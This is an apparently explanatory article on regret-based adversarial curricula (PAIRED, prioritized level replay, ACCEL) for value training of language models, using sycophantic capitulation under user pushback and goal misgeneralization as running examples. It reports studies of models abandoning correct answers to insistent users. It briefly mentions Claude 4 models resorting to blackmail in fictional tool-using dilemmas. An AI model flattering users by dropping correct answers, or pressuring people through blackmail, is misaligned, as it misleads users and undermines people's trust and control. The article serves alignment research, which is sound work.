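# Adversarial curricula for finding and correcting a model's behavioral weaknesses in value training

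## What it means to aim value training at a model's failures

An adversarial curriculum is training in which an automatic generator keeps choosing or inventing situations where the model does badly. Researchers developed the idea for simulated agents that navigate mazes or drive around tracks, where a program can create new courses and measure how well the agent does on them. Value training is the part of a language model's training that shapes how it behaves and what it prioritizes, such as honesty or care for the user, rather than what it is able to do. In an adversarial curriculum for value training, a generator searches for conversations in which an assistant departs from its intended values, and training concentrates on those conversations.

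### How training shapes a model's behavior

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This stage, pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge but does not make it an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) outlines the stages that developers usually add. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good reply. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, these are scored, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check the answer to a math problem but can't check tact or honesty that way, so scores for those usually come from a judge, which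 is a model, often a language model with written criteria, that grades replies. All of these stages change the model's policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into a reply.

The judge's criteria can come from a published document that describes how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Anthropic's constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School that such a document matters more as a tool for creating and grading training data than as an instruction to the model.

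Training also needs prompts, and the simplest practice is to collect them once and sample from the collection at random. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, argue that prompts differ in how much a model can still learn from them, and that these differences change as the model trains. Treating every prompt alike therefore wastes effort, and the model stops learning once it has mastered the collection.

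The waste is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and the update compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When answers are graded right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, the rewards are all equal with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight answers per prompt, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested a small model on 37,970 math problems before GRPO training. On 51.4% of them, its eight answers were either all right or all wrong. Uniform sampling would use about half its computation on prompts like these.

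Training on conversations probably wastes effort in a different way. A judge that grades on a fine scale will seldom give all eight replies the same score, so nearly every prompt produces an update. But GRPO divides each score difference by the spread of scores within the group, which magnifies small gaps. On a prompt the model already handles well, the update may then push it toward whichever acceptable reply happened to score slightly higher.

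A fixed collection can also leave out the cases that matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats without tools. In some fictional dilemmas where the model could act through tools, it resorted to blackmail, which they attribute largely to gaps in safety training. They also point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave and train on all of them. Drawing at random from a much bigger space may not solve this, because random draws of simulated environments become less likely to hit a useful case as the space grows, as Jiang (2023) observes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*.

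### An assistant under pushback

Suppose an assistant answers a question correctly, and the user insists that the answer is wrong without giving a good reason. The assistant should keep its answer. Giving in is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested this by having one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. In one run the user believed that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically, and gave in on the twelfth turn. Over 100 false beliefs of this kind, four commercial models ended up without the correct position in 25% to 51% of cases within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. (A few points of that, between 2 and 8 depending on the model, are cases where the model did not know the answer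 to begin with.)

The standard stages of training do not reliably stop models from dropping correct answers under rebuttal. Yang and colleagues measured how often three small open models did this on math and medical questions after each stage. The rate fell between pretraining and the finished model from 66% to 43% in SmolLM3, from 78% to 68% in OLMo 3 and from 59% to 46% in Tülu 3.

Giving in to pushback is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. A scenario is one of those situations, and in this example a generator could vary many features of it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) sorts the ways of putting a claim into eight dimensions. The user can claim expertise or disclaim it, sound sure or unsure, cite a friend or an article, or mention that the answer will go into a very important project. The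 number of turns and the tone can also vary. In the SPINE conversations, emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often of any tactic, in 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user tried one.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as factors are combined. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) crossed the user's claimed role, the evidence offered, the timing of the challenge and whether the model had the verified answer available. This produced 48 conditions, or 24,000 scenarios across 500 medical questions, without varying the tone or continuing the argument past a single challenge.

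It is also hard to guess in advance which of these features matter. In the medical study, the odds of giving in to a challenge were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Seo and colleagues, who used short factual questions and a single turn, found that stakes mattered little and that claimed expertise hardly mattered, with accuracy differing by at most 0.02 between experts and non-experts. Wording a false claim as a shared belief ("we think the answer is...") did the most harm in their study. Ping and colleagues found that citing several invented sources raised the rate of giving in from 2.0% to 3.1% when the false claim came with the original question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the model had already answered. These results can all be right, since the questions and set-ups differ. But a designer who based a fixed set of scenarios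 on one study would have missed much of what another found, which is a practical argument for a generator that tests the model at hand.

The behavior to train is keeping right answers under challenge while still correcting wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with the same doubtful remark. When Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. A score that penalized every changed answer would discourage the model from correcting wrong answers as well as from abandoning right ones.

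### Choosing scenarios by regret

Papers on adversarial curricula call the model in training the student. The generator, which many papers call the teacher or the adversary, is the process that chooses or creates the student's scenarios. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the general method unsupervised environment design (UED). A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the generator keeps setting those features to suit the student's current policy, with no human labelling. For the assistant under pushback, the open features would be the user's claimed role, the tone, the stakes and the number of turns.

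What separates one generator from another is the rule by which it chooses. The usual baseline, domain randomization, draws scenarios at random from a fixed distribution and ignores how the student is doing. A second kind of generator seeks out the scenarios where the student's score is lowest. A third maximizes regret, the best score achievable in a scenario minus the score the student gets there. If U(s, π) is the average score of policy π in scenario s, then

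Regret(s, π) = max U(s, π′) − U(s, π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that the student could have followed.

Dennis and colleagues compared the three rules on mazes. Random placement rarely produced wall-like structures. The generator trained to lower scores was rewarded for making the goal unreachable, which guarantees a low score but teaches the agent nothing. The regret generator produced mazes that were hard but solvable, because no policy could do better on an unsolvable maze, so its regret is zero. Ye and colleagues applied the scheme to language models, with a "creator" that writes prompts and a "solver" that replies. Regret is then the gap in reward between the best possible policy's replies and the solver's.

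Three scenarios, with invented scores from 0 to 1, show how the rules differ.

| Scenario | Student's score | Best achievable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the user asks once whether Paris is really the capital of France | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Weak spot: a self-described physician disputes a correct medical answer for six turns | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hopeless: the user disputes a question so obscure that almost no policy gets it right in the first place | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

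Random choice gives each scenario a third of the training, with an average possible gain of 0.25 per draw. A generator that selects for the lowest score always picks the hopeless scenario, where the student can gain at most 0.1. A generator that selects for the highest regret picks the weak spot, where the student can gain 0.6. If training then raises the student's score there to 0.85, regret falls to 0.05 and the generator switches to another scenario. The process is a curriculum because the training scenarios change as the student improves.

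The regret values are correct only if the "best achievable" column is accurate. If someone mistakenly estimated the best score in the hopeless scenario at 0.8, its regret would also be 0.8, and the regret generator would choose the same scenario as the generator that seeks low scores. In a maze, a second agent can prove that the goal is reachable by reaching it, but the best score for a reply in a conversation is much harder to estimate.

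### When a weakness is real

A regret generator returns any case with a high regret score, even if the score comes from a contrived conversation, an unlucky sample, a reply that was fine, or a bad grade. A weakness worth training on should therefore arise in situations people could bring to the model, recur, violate the stated values, and not be a mistake by the judge.

Some simulated conversations are more realistic than others. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticize SPINE for cross-examining the model almost without pause for up to 25 turns. Their own simulated user sends only five messages, in scenarios loosely based on real forum questions, and has a profile, a plan and a texting style. Another model then reads a trial conversation and checks, among other things, that the user sounds human. Some real users surely do argue for 25 turns, but SPINE's five-turn figures,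 which are already high, look like the better guide to ordinary use.

A tester has to sample more than once to tell whether a failure recurs. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) draw 20 replies to each item, because a model that gives in one time in five will still hold firm in its single most likely reply, and a tester who reads only that reply will miss the problem. Twenty draws would catch such a model at least once about 99% of the time. A weakness should also survive rewording. On 36 questions, moving an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question raised the rate of giving in by 19 percentage points in one small model and lowered it by about 8 in another. If a failure depends on a detail like that, the weakness may lie in the prompt template.

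Whether a reply violates the stated values can be the hardest of the four to settle. Pulipaka and colleagues count yielding to insistence as a failure, but their rules require the model to revise its view when the user brings real evidence. They also score sympathy on its own scale, so a reply can acknowledge a user's frustration without losing marks for flattery. But Carlsmith concedes that Claude's constitution leaves many cases to the model's overall judgment, and in those cases two careful readers could disagree about whether a reply was a failure.

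Judges make mistakes too. A human annotator agreed with the SPINE judge on 88 of 100 turns. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the judge matched the majority of four annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another. That is good enough to compare models on a benchmark, where many of the errors average out, but a generator that searches for failures also selects for the judge's errors. Suppose a student fails in 5 scenarios out of 100 and the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, in either direction. On average, it will flag 4.5 real failures and 9.5 replies that were fine. If a generator keeps the flagged scenarios and builds new ones from them, about two thirds of the scenarios it builds from will be the judge's mistakes.

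There are four competing views about what a model should train on. The first is that it should train where regret is highest, and some who hold this view add that doing so keeps the model from learning the wrong goal. The second is that it should train on scenarios it gets right some of the time, which score highest on learnability, p(1−p), where p is the model's success rate. The third is that developers should search widely for new kinds of situation. The fourth, which draws on the results of Kutasov and colleagues, is that training should teach the principles behind good behavior instead of correcting failures one at a time. People who hold these views disagree about how far the known failures of regret methods in mazes and driving carry over to language, whether anyone can measure regret in a conversation, whether opponents trained against a model keep finding new weaknesses, and whether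 training removes a weakness or only hides it.

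## The case for training where regret is highest

The original work on unsupervised environment design makes two claims for choosing scenarios by regret. First, regret is low both in scenarios the student has mastered and in those it cannot solve, so the generator has to aim between these extremes, and the scenarios get harder as the student improves. Second, if the process settles, the student's policy is guaranteed to have the smallest possible maximum regret.

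Such a guarantee would be useful in value training because average regret can be low even when a model fails badly in rare cases. Suppose an assistant behaves perfectly in 999 kinds of conversation and has a regret of 0.9 in one more. Its average regret is under 0.001, but everyone who starts that kind of conversation gets a bad reply, and people who want to exploit the weakness can start one on purpose.

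### What minimax regret prefers

Minimax regret is the aim of finding the policy that achieves

min over π of [ max over s of Regret(s, π) ].

The inner maximum is reached at the scenario where policy π falls furthest short of what was achievable, and the outer minimum at the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. Dennis and colleagues trace the rule to Savage, who proposed it in 1951 for choices where nobody can assign probabilities to the circumstances. Drawing scenarios at random corresponds to Laplace's older rule, which treats all circumstances as equally likely. Generating scenarios that produce low scores corresponds to maximin, which means choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest.

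Two small examples in their appendix show that maximin and minimax regret can select different policies. In one, policy A scores 0 in both of two scenarios, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects A because its worst score is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. An assistant that declined every request would be much like A.

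In the other example, a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 in all five scenarios. Five riskier policies each score 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the other, with each policy failing in a different scenario. The risky policies have a higher average, 80, but each has a regret of 100 in the scenario where it fails. The steady policy's largest regret is 25, so minimax regret selects it. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists, every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the two classes is wider than the spread within either.

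The example assumes that the student commits to a single policy. A student that picked one of the five risky policies at random each time would average 80 in every scenario. Its largest regret would be 20, which is lower than the steady policy's, but it would fail one time in five. Language models sample their replies at random, so for them minimax regret could favor occasional failures unless the score penalizes failure heavily enough.

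### The equilibrium argument

The guarantee comes from treating training as a game. The generator chooses a mix of scenarios to maximize the student's average regret, and the student chooses a policy to minimize it. The student can minimize regret by maximizing its score, because the best achievable score in a scenario doesn't depend on what the student does. The two are in a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Let v be the student's average regret on the generator's mix at such an equilibrium.

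1. If the student's regret were above v in some scenario, the generator would earn more by always choosing that scenario. At equilibrium it can't earn more, so the student's regret is at most v everywhere.
2. If another policy averaged less than v on the generator's mix, the student would do better by switching to it. At equilibrium it can't do better, so every other policy averages at least v on that mix and must have a regret of at least v in some scenario.

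The student's worst-case regret is therefore v, and no policy has a lower one. For the assistant under pushback, a v of 0.05 would mean that no combination of claimed role, tone, stakes and number of turns could make it do more than 0.05 worse than the best achievable behavior.

The argument needs several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues emphasize in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that their theory does not guarantee this. The argument also assumes that the generator knows the true regret and can produce every scenario in the space. Finally, it assumes that the student can adopt any policy that would lower its regret, and that it trains only on the generator's mix of scenarios.

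Even if all of this holds, the bound covers only the scenarios the designer made possible. If the simulated users never make emotional appeals, the bound doesn't cover how the assistant responds to them. The bound also applies to regret as measured by the judge's score, so if the judge scores flattery highly, the assistant would achieve low regret by flattering people. And v is the smallest worst-case regret achievable, which could still be large.

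### PAIRED: a second student as the yardstick

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a new maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent, the antagonist. They called the student the protagonist and named the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). One round of training goes as follows.

1. The generator builds a maze on a grid with 169 free cells. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
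2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the student's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this number and the student to lower it.

The generator and the antagonist share a reward, which they earn only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the student can't. The worst-case guarantee carries over to PAIRED if they together find the best possible response to the student. Without that coordination, the guarantee is only that at equilibrium the student does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario, which means little if the antagonist is poor. Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a fixed antagonist, where the best performer in a pair or a population set the standard. These did worse on unfamiliar mazes than the original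 but better than random placement.

Difficulty should rise gradually because agents earn more reward for solving a maze faster. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9·M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 for one that takes 200. If the student fails both, the short maze gives more regret, so the generator does best by proposing the easiest maze that the student still fails. Once the student learns it, the generator has to find something harder. If a judge's score for a conversation includes no bonus for speed, this reason for starting with easy cases doesn't apply.

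In tests on human-designed mazes, students trained with PAIRED solved a spiral labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students trained against an adversary rewarded for lowering their scores and 0% for students trained on random mazes. On a harder branching maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary pushed on its joints. At full strength, the adversary rewarded for lowering scores drove the robot's reward to zero, whereas the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

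The maze comparison gave PAIRED an advantage, however, because its generator could place 50 blocks while the random baseline used 25. When Jiang, Dennis and colleagues gave both methods 50 blocks, random placement did better than PAIRED.

### Prioritized level replay

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it places dozens of objects before it gets any reward. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoids this problem by using an ordinary random program to create levels. The method only selects which levels the student should see again.

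To do this, it uses the student's value function, a network that predicts at each step how much reward is still to come. After each attempt, the method scores the level by the average absolute gap between prediction and outcome. The idea is that outcomes are predictable on levels the student has mastered and on levels far too hard for it, so the large gaps occur at the edge of its ability.

When the method replays a level, it picks level i with probability

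P(i) = (1 − ρ)·P_S(i) + ρ·P_C(i).

P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where rank is the level's rank by score. P_C is proportional to the time since the level was last played, because scores go out of date as the student changes. ρ sets the balance between the two, and β controls how strongly replay favors the top-ranked levels. Later maze experiments set both ρ and β to 0.3, which gives the top-ranked maze about 61% of the replays and the next one about 6%. Each visit produces a new score, so a maze drops in the ranking once the student can solve it reliably.

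The researchers tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. Students trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. On average, they scored 28% higher than students trained with uniform sampling. An image-augmentation method raised scores by 30% by itself, and combining the two methods raised them by 76%. In two other maze environments, the method shifted from replaying easy levels to replaying hard ones during training, although it had no information about difficulty.

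### Learning only from replayed scenarios

Prioritized level replay began as a heuristic with no guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by describing it as a game with two teachers: a curator that picks high-regret levels for replay, and a random generator that supplies new ones. In the original method the student learns from both. If the curator supplies a fraction p of the training and scores range from B⁻ to B⁺, they show that the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to

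2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

With scores from 0 to 1 and half of the training on replayed levels, this comes to 1, which is no guarantee at all. The random levels can pull the student toward policies that do well in typical scenarios and badly in a few unusual ones. The remedy is to set p to 1, so that the student attempts new levels but does not learn from them. Robust prioritized level replay then works like this:

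1. Half of the time, draw a new random scenario. The student attempts it with learning switched off. Estimate the regret and, if it is high enough, put the scenario in a buffer (4,000 mazes in the main experiments).
2. The other half of the time, replay a scenario from the buffer, train the student on it and update its regret estimate.

The equivalent for an assistant would be to run many varied conversations, grade them all, and train only on those with high estimated regret.

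### Two standard estimates of regret

The guarantee also requires the curator to rank scenarios by regret, which is different from the size of a prediction error. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two substitutes for regret that don't need a second agent.

Positive value loss averages how far the outcome exceeded the prediction, and counts disappointments as zero:

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ).

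Here δₖ is the surprise at step k, which is the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. The constants γ and λ reduce the weight of later steps. If both are 1, the inner sum is the reward earned from step t onward minus the reward predicted at step t.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the best score R_max that the student has ever achieved in the scenario:

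(1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)),

where V(sₜ) is the prediction at step t.

In an invented example, the student averages 0.3 in a scenario where the best achievable score is 1.0, so the true regret is 0.7. All the reward comes at the end, and the student's value function predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at three points along the way.

| This attempt's score | Best score so far | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
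| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Positive value loss changes from one attempt to the next with the student's luck. MaxMC is steadier, but it can't detect an achievement that the student has never come close to. In the last row both estimates are zero while the true regret is still 0.7. This is how the estimates screen out impossible scenarios, and it would also screen out a bad habit with no exceptions. An assistant that gives in to every self-described physician never produces the good outcome that would reveal its regret. (Later work found that both estimates largely follow the student's success rate.)

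### Results in mazes and on race tracks

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained students for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 blocks and tested them on eight unfamiliar kinds of maze. In a second experiment, they trained students to drive on randomly shaped tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Method | Mazes (0 to 1) | Formula One circuits |
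|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust version | 0.6 | 534 |

Students trained by a generator designed to minimize their scores got 0.0 in the mazes. The two replay methods used the same regret estimates, so their results differ because the robust version doesn't learn from random scenarios. The robust version did better with half as many student updates, and after training for twice as long it reached 0.7 in the mazes. On the circuits, it also beat a specialized driving agent from earlier work, which scored 477 in a single training run.

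PAIRED did worse than random sampling in both experiments. On the race tracks, its generator exploited chance differences between the two agents by producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The results therefore support using regret to select scenarios, but they are evidence against training a generator to create them, at least where random search can find good ones.

A maze run took about 40 hours with random sampling and 100 with replay, so a comparison at equal computing time would probably shrink replay's advantage over random sampling. With 50 blocks instead of 25, random mazes were complex enough that nearly all the methods did about equally well after 500 million steps. A regret curriculum helps most when useful scenarios are rare in the random distribution, but not so rare that random search never finds any.

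### ACCEL: editing the scenarios that already work

If useful scenarios are very uncommon, filtering random ones will fail. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore added a step in which new scenarios come from old ones. Their method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), follows robust replay except for what happens after the student trains on a scenario from the buffer:

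1. Make a few random edits to the scenario, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal.
2. Have the student attempt the edited version with learning switched off.
3. Keep the edited version in the buffer if its estimated regret (they used positive value loss) is high.

In the maze experiments, the buffer started with empty rooms. Over many rounds of editing and selection, the rooms turned into complicated mazes, though the method doesn't reward complexity directly.

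The researchers tested students on mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL students solved 53%, robust replay students solved 25%, and students trained with the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand rule, a general strategy for solving mazes, so they had learned more than specific layouts.

In another experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times the result for robust replay. In a simpler version of the same environment, it solved 12% of the hardest terrains, compared with 1% for robust replay. ACCEL's terrains were comparable in difficulty to those of POET, a method that evolves many terrains and specialized robots together, but ACCEL used under 0.5% as many simulation steps.

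ACCEL and robust replay select scenarios by the same rule, so these gains come from the source of the candidates. In the walking task, starting from simple terrain mattered more than editing did. This suggests that in value training, the source of candidate conversations deserves as much attention as the formula for ranking them.

ACCEL depends on regret changing smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret scenario usually produces another. This seems reasonable when the edit moves blocks in a maze. In conversations, a small edit can have a large effect, as moving the answer-format instruction did in the study by Gupta and colleagues. A designer could still edit conversations and check each result, as ACCEL does, but more of the edits might be wasted.

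### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

The equilibrium argument describes real training poorly. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the original proof assumes the student chooses from a finite list of fixed policies. When both players are neural networks, the minimax theorem behind the proof no longer applies, and training is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a related difficulty. The student's behavior shapes the curriculum, which in turn shapes what the student experiences, so the training data keep shifting.

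Monette and colleagues replace the neural generator with a list of scenarios and adjust the probability of each. They add a bonus for spreading out the probability and let the probabilities adapt much faster than the student. They prove that this version converges to a point where small changes help neither side. This result is weaker than the original, since a much better policy could exist further away, and the proof covers only a finite list of scenarios. In their experiments, they dropped some of the theoretical assumptions because the method performed better without them. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

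*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve estimates of regret by adding a term for how badly a model of the environment predicts what happens next. It also gives priority to scenarios where practice seems to help with other scenarios. The method builds on ACCEL. Its median success rate in unfamiliar mazes was higher after 10,000 updates than ACCEL's was after 20,000, and it took about 14 hours instead of 27.

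Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both standard regret estimates miss the hardest levels. Their test case is a maze with a locked door. The student can walk around the door in most random layouts, and the rare layouts where it needs the key are much harder. Their own estimate counts the score a student loses within an attempt. If the student reaches a position from which it is predicted to score 0.9 and then fails, the estimate counts the lost 0.9 as regret, because a better policy could have collected it. This works only if the predictions are accurate and the environment responds the same way each time. They also set the regret estimate to zero for any maze the student has never solved, because an overoptimistic prediction could make an impossible maze look promising.

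One study found that replay methods fail as mazes get larger, because random generation rarely produces the levels that matter. The researchers returned to a trained generator, which builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it. The generator then gets feedback on each part instead of one reward for the whole maze. In large mazes, this outperformed all the existing methods they tested. A simulated user who writes each message after reading the assistant's last reply already works similarly, so this approach may suit conversations better than designing the whole scenario in advance.

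Researchers still use regret, but no longer by default. *SPADE* (2026) derives a regret signal from hints and uses it to generate executable training environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by learnability, partly because computing exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where choosing training scenarios with the lowest scores worked better than choosing those with the highest estimated regret. The researchers trained an agent to cook with a partner in a video game, then tested it alongside a model of a human player in five unfamiliar kitchens. Selecting by low score gave better results in all five. They suggest that regret methods suit competitive games, whereas cooks share a reward. That would matter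 for assistants, which are supposed to cooperate with their users. But the researchers had also used a path-finding program to check that every training kitchen was workable. This check removes most of the impossible scenarios that usually ruin a generator that seeks low scores, and avoiding those scenarios is much of the reason for preferring regret. A developer who could screen out hopeless conversations in the same way might not need to estimate regret.

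## The case that regret training prevents wrong goals

So far, the evidence for regret curricula has concerned skill, such as solving harder mazes or driving better on unfamiliar tracks. In value training, a model may have all the skill it needs but use it for the wrong purpose. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that regret training helps with this problem too. If they are right, this is the strongest reason to use regret curricula in value training.

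### Right reward, wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game where an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can get much further toward a bad outcome.

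The CoinRun reward was correct and needed no repair, since the agent earned it only for reaching coins. A developer can repair a misspecified reward, but that addresses a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in goal misspecification, the goal a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

It is hard to predict which wrong goal a model will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than color.

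The assistant under pushback could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the user is right in nearly every training conversation where they dispute an answer. The assistant could learn to settle on the correct answer or to agree with the user, and the two goals lead to different replies only when the user is wrong.

### What near-optimal training permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the intended goal the "true goal" and use "proxy goal" for the one that resembles it in training. A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a set amount, C, below the best achievable score on the true goal. For the assistant, conversations with mistaken users are distinguishing.

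Let α be the share of distinguishing scenarios in training and β their share after deployment. The worrying case is when α is tiny and β is large. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so the theorems concern policies within a tolerance ε of it. Scores run from 0 to 1. U(train, π) and U(deploy, π) are policy π's average true scores on the training and deployment mixes of scenarios.

The theorem about ordinary training, which maximizes the average score on a fixed mix, is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal everywhere and satisfies both

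U(train, π) ≥ max U(train, π′) − ε and

U(deploy, π) < max U(deploy, π′) − βC.

A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing scenarios. Distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of training, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

The theorem about regret training is that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for every possible deployment mix

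U(deploy, π) ≥ max U(deploy, π′) − ε.

The proof relies on the student seeing which scenario it is in. Some policy can then act optimally in every scenario, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every scenario, and therefore on any mix of scenarios.

Suppose that 1% of the disputes in training involve a mistaken user and the tolerance is 0.02. An assistant that always gives in scores 1 when the user is right and 0 when the user is wrong. Its training average is 0.99 out of a possible 1, so training could stop there. If half of the users who dispute an answer after deployment are mistaken, its average falls to 0.5. The same assistant fails under minimax regret, because its regret with a mistaken user is 1. An assistant that passes scores at most 0.02 below the best possible average, whatever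 share of its users are mistaken.

Raising the share of mistaken users to 3% would rule out an assistant that always gives in, since its average loss would be 0.03. It would still allow an assistant that gives in to two thirds of mistaken users.

These theorems prove less than they might seem to. The theorem about ordinary training shows that a bad policy can pass, but not whether training would find that policy or a good one. The theorem about regret training follows almost directly from the definition of minimax regret. A tolerance of 2% is also much stricter for the worst case than for the average. If 1% of users are mistaken, ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.0002 would also hold the assistant's average loss with them to 0.02. Regret training can avoid the need for such precision by making the rare scenarios common in training.

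That depends on the generator finding them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect generators. If the average regret on the generator's mix is within δ of the student's maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. If the generator never produces a mistaken user, δ could be close to 1, and the guarantee would be useless.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games, where a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

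| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training scenario | Distinguishing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

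The experiments varied the share of distinguishing scenarios in the training distribution from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also included shares of 0 and 1. They compared domain randomization with two regret methods, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL. To limit ACCEL's advantage, they allowed it to edit walls and starting positions but not to turn an ordinary scenario into a distinguishing one.

The researchers ran each regret method with two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate, much like MaxMC, compares the student's best score so far in a scenario with its current average. The exact estimate replaces the best score so far with the true maximum, which a program computes by solving the maze. For a Keys and Chests maze, the program had to check 21,600 orders of collection. The researchers then tested every student on the distinguishing scenarios.

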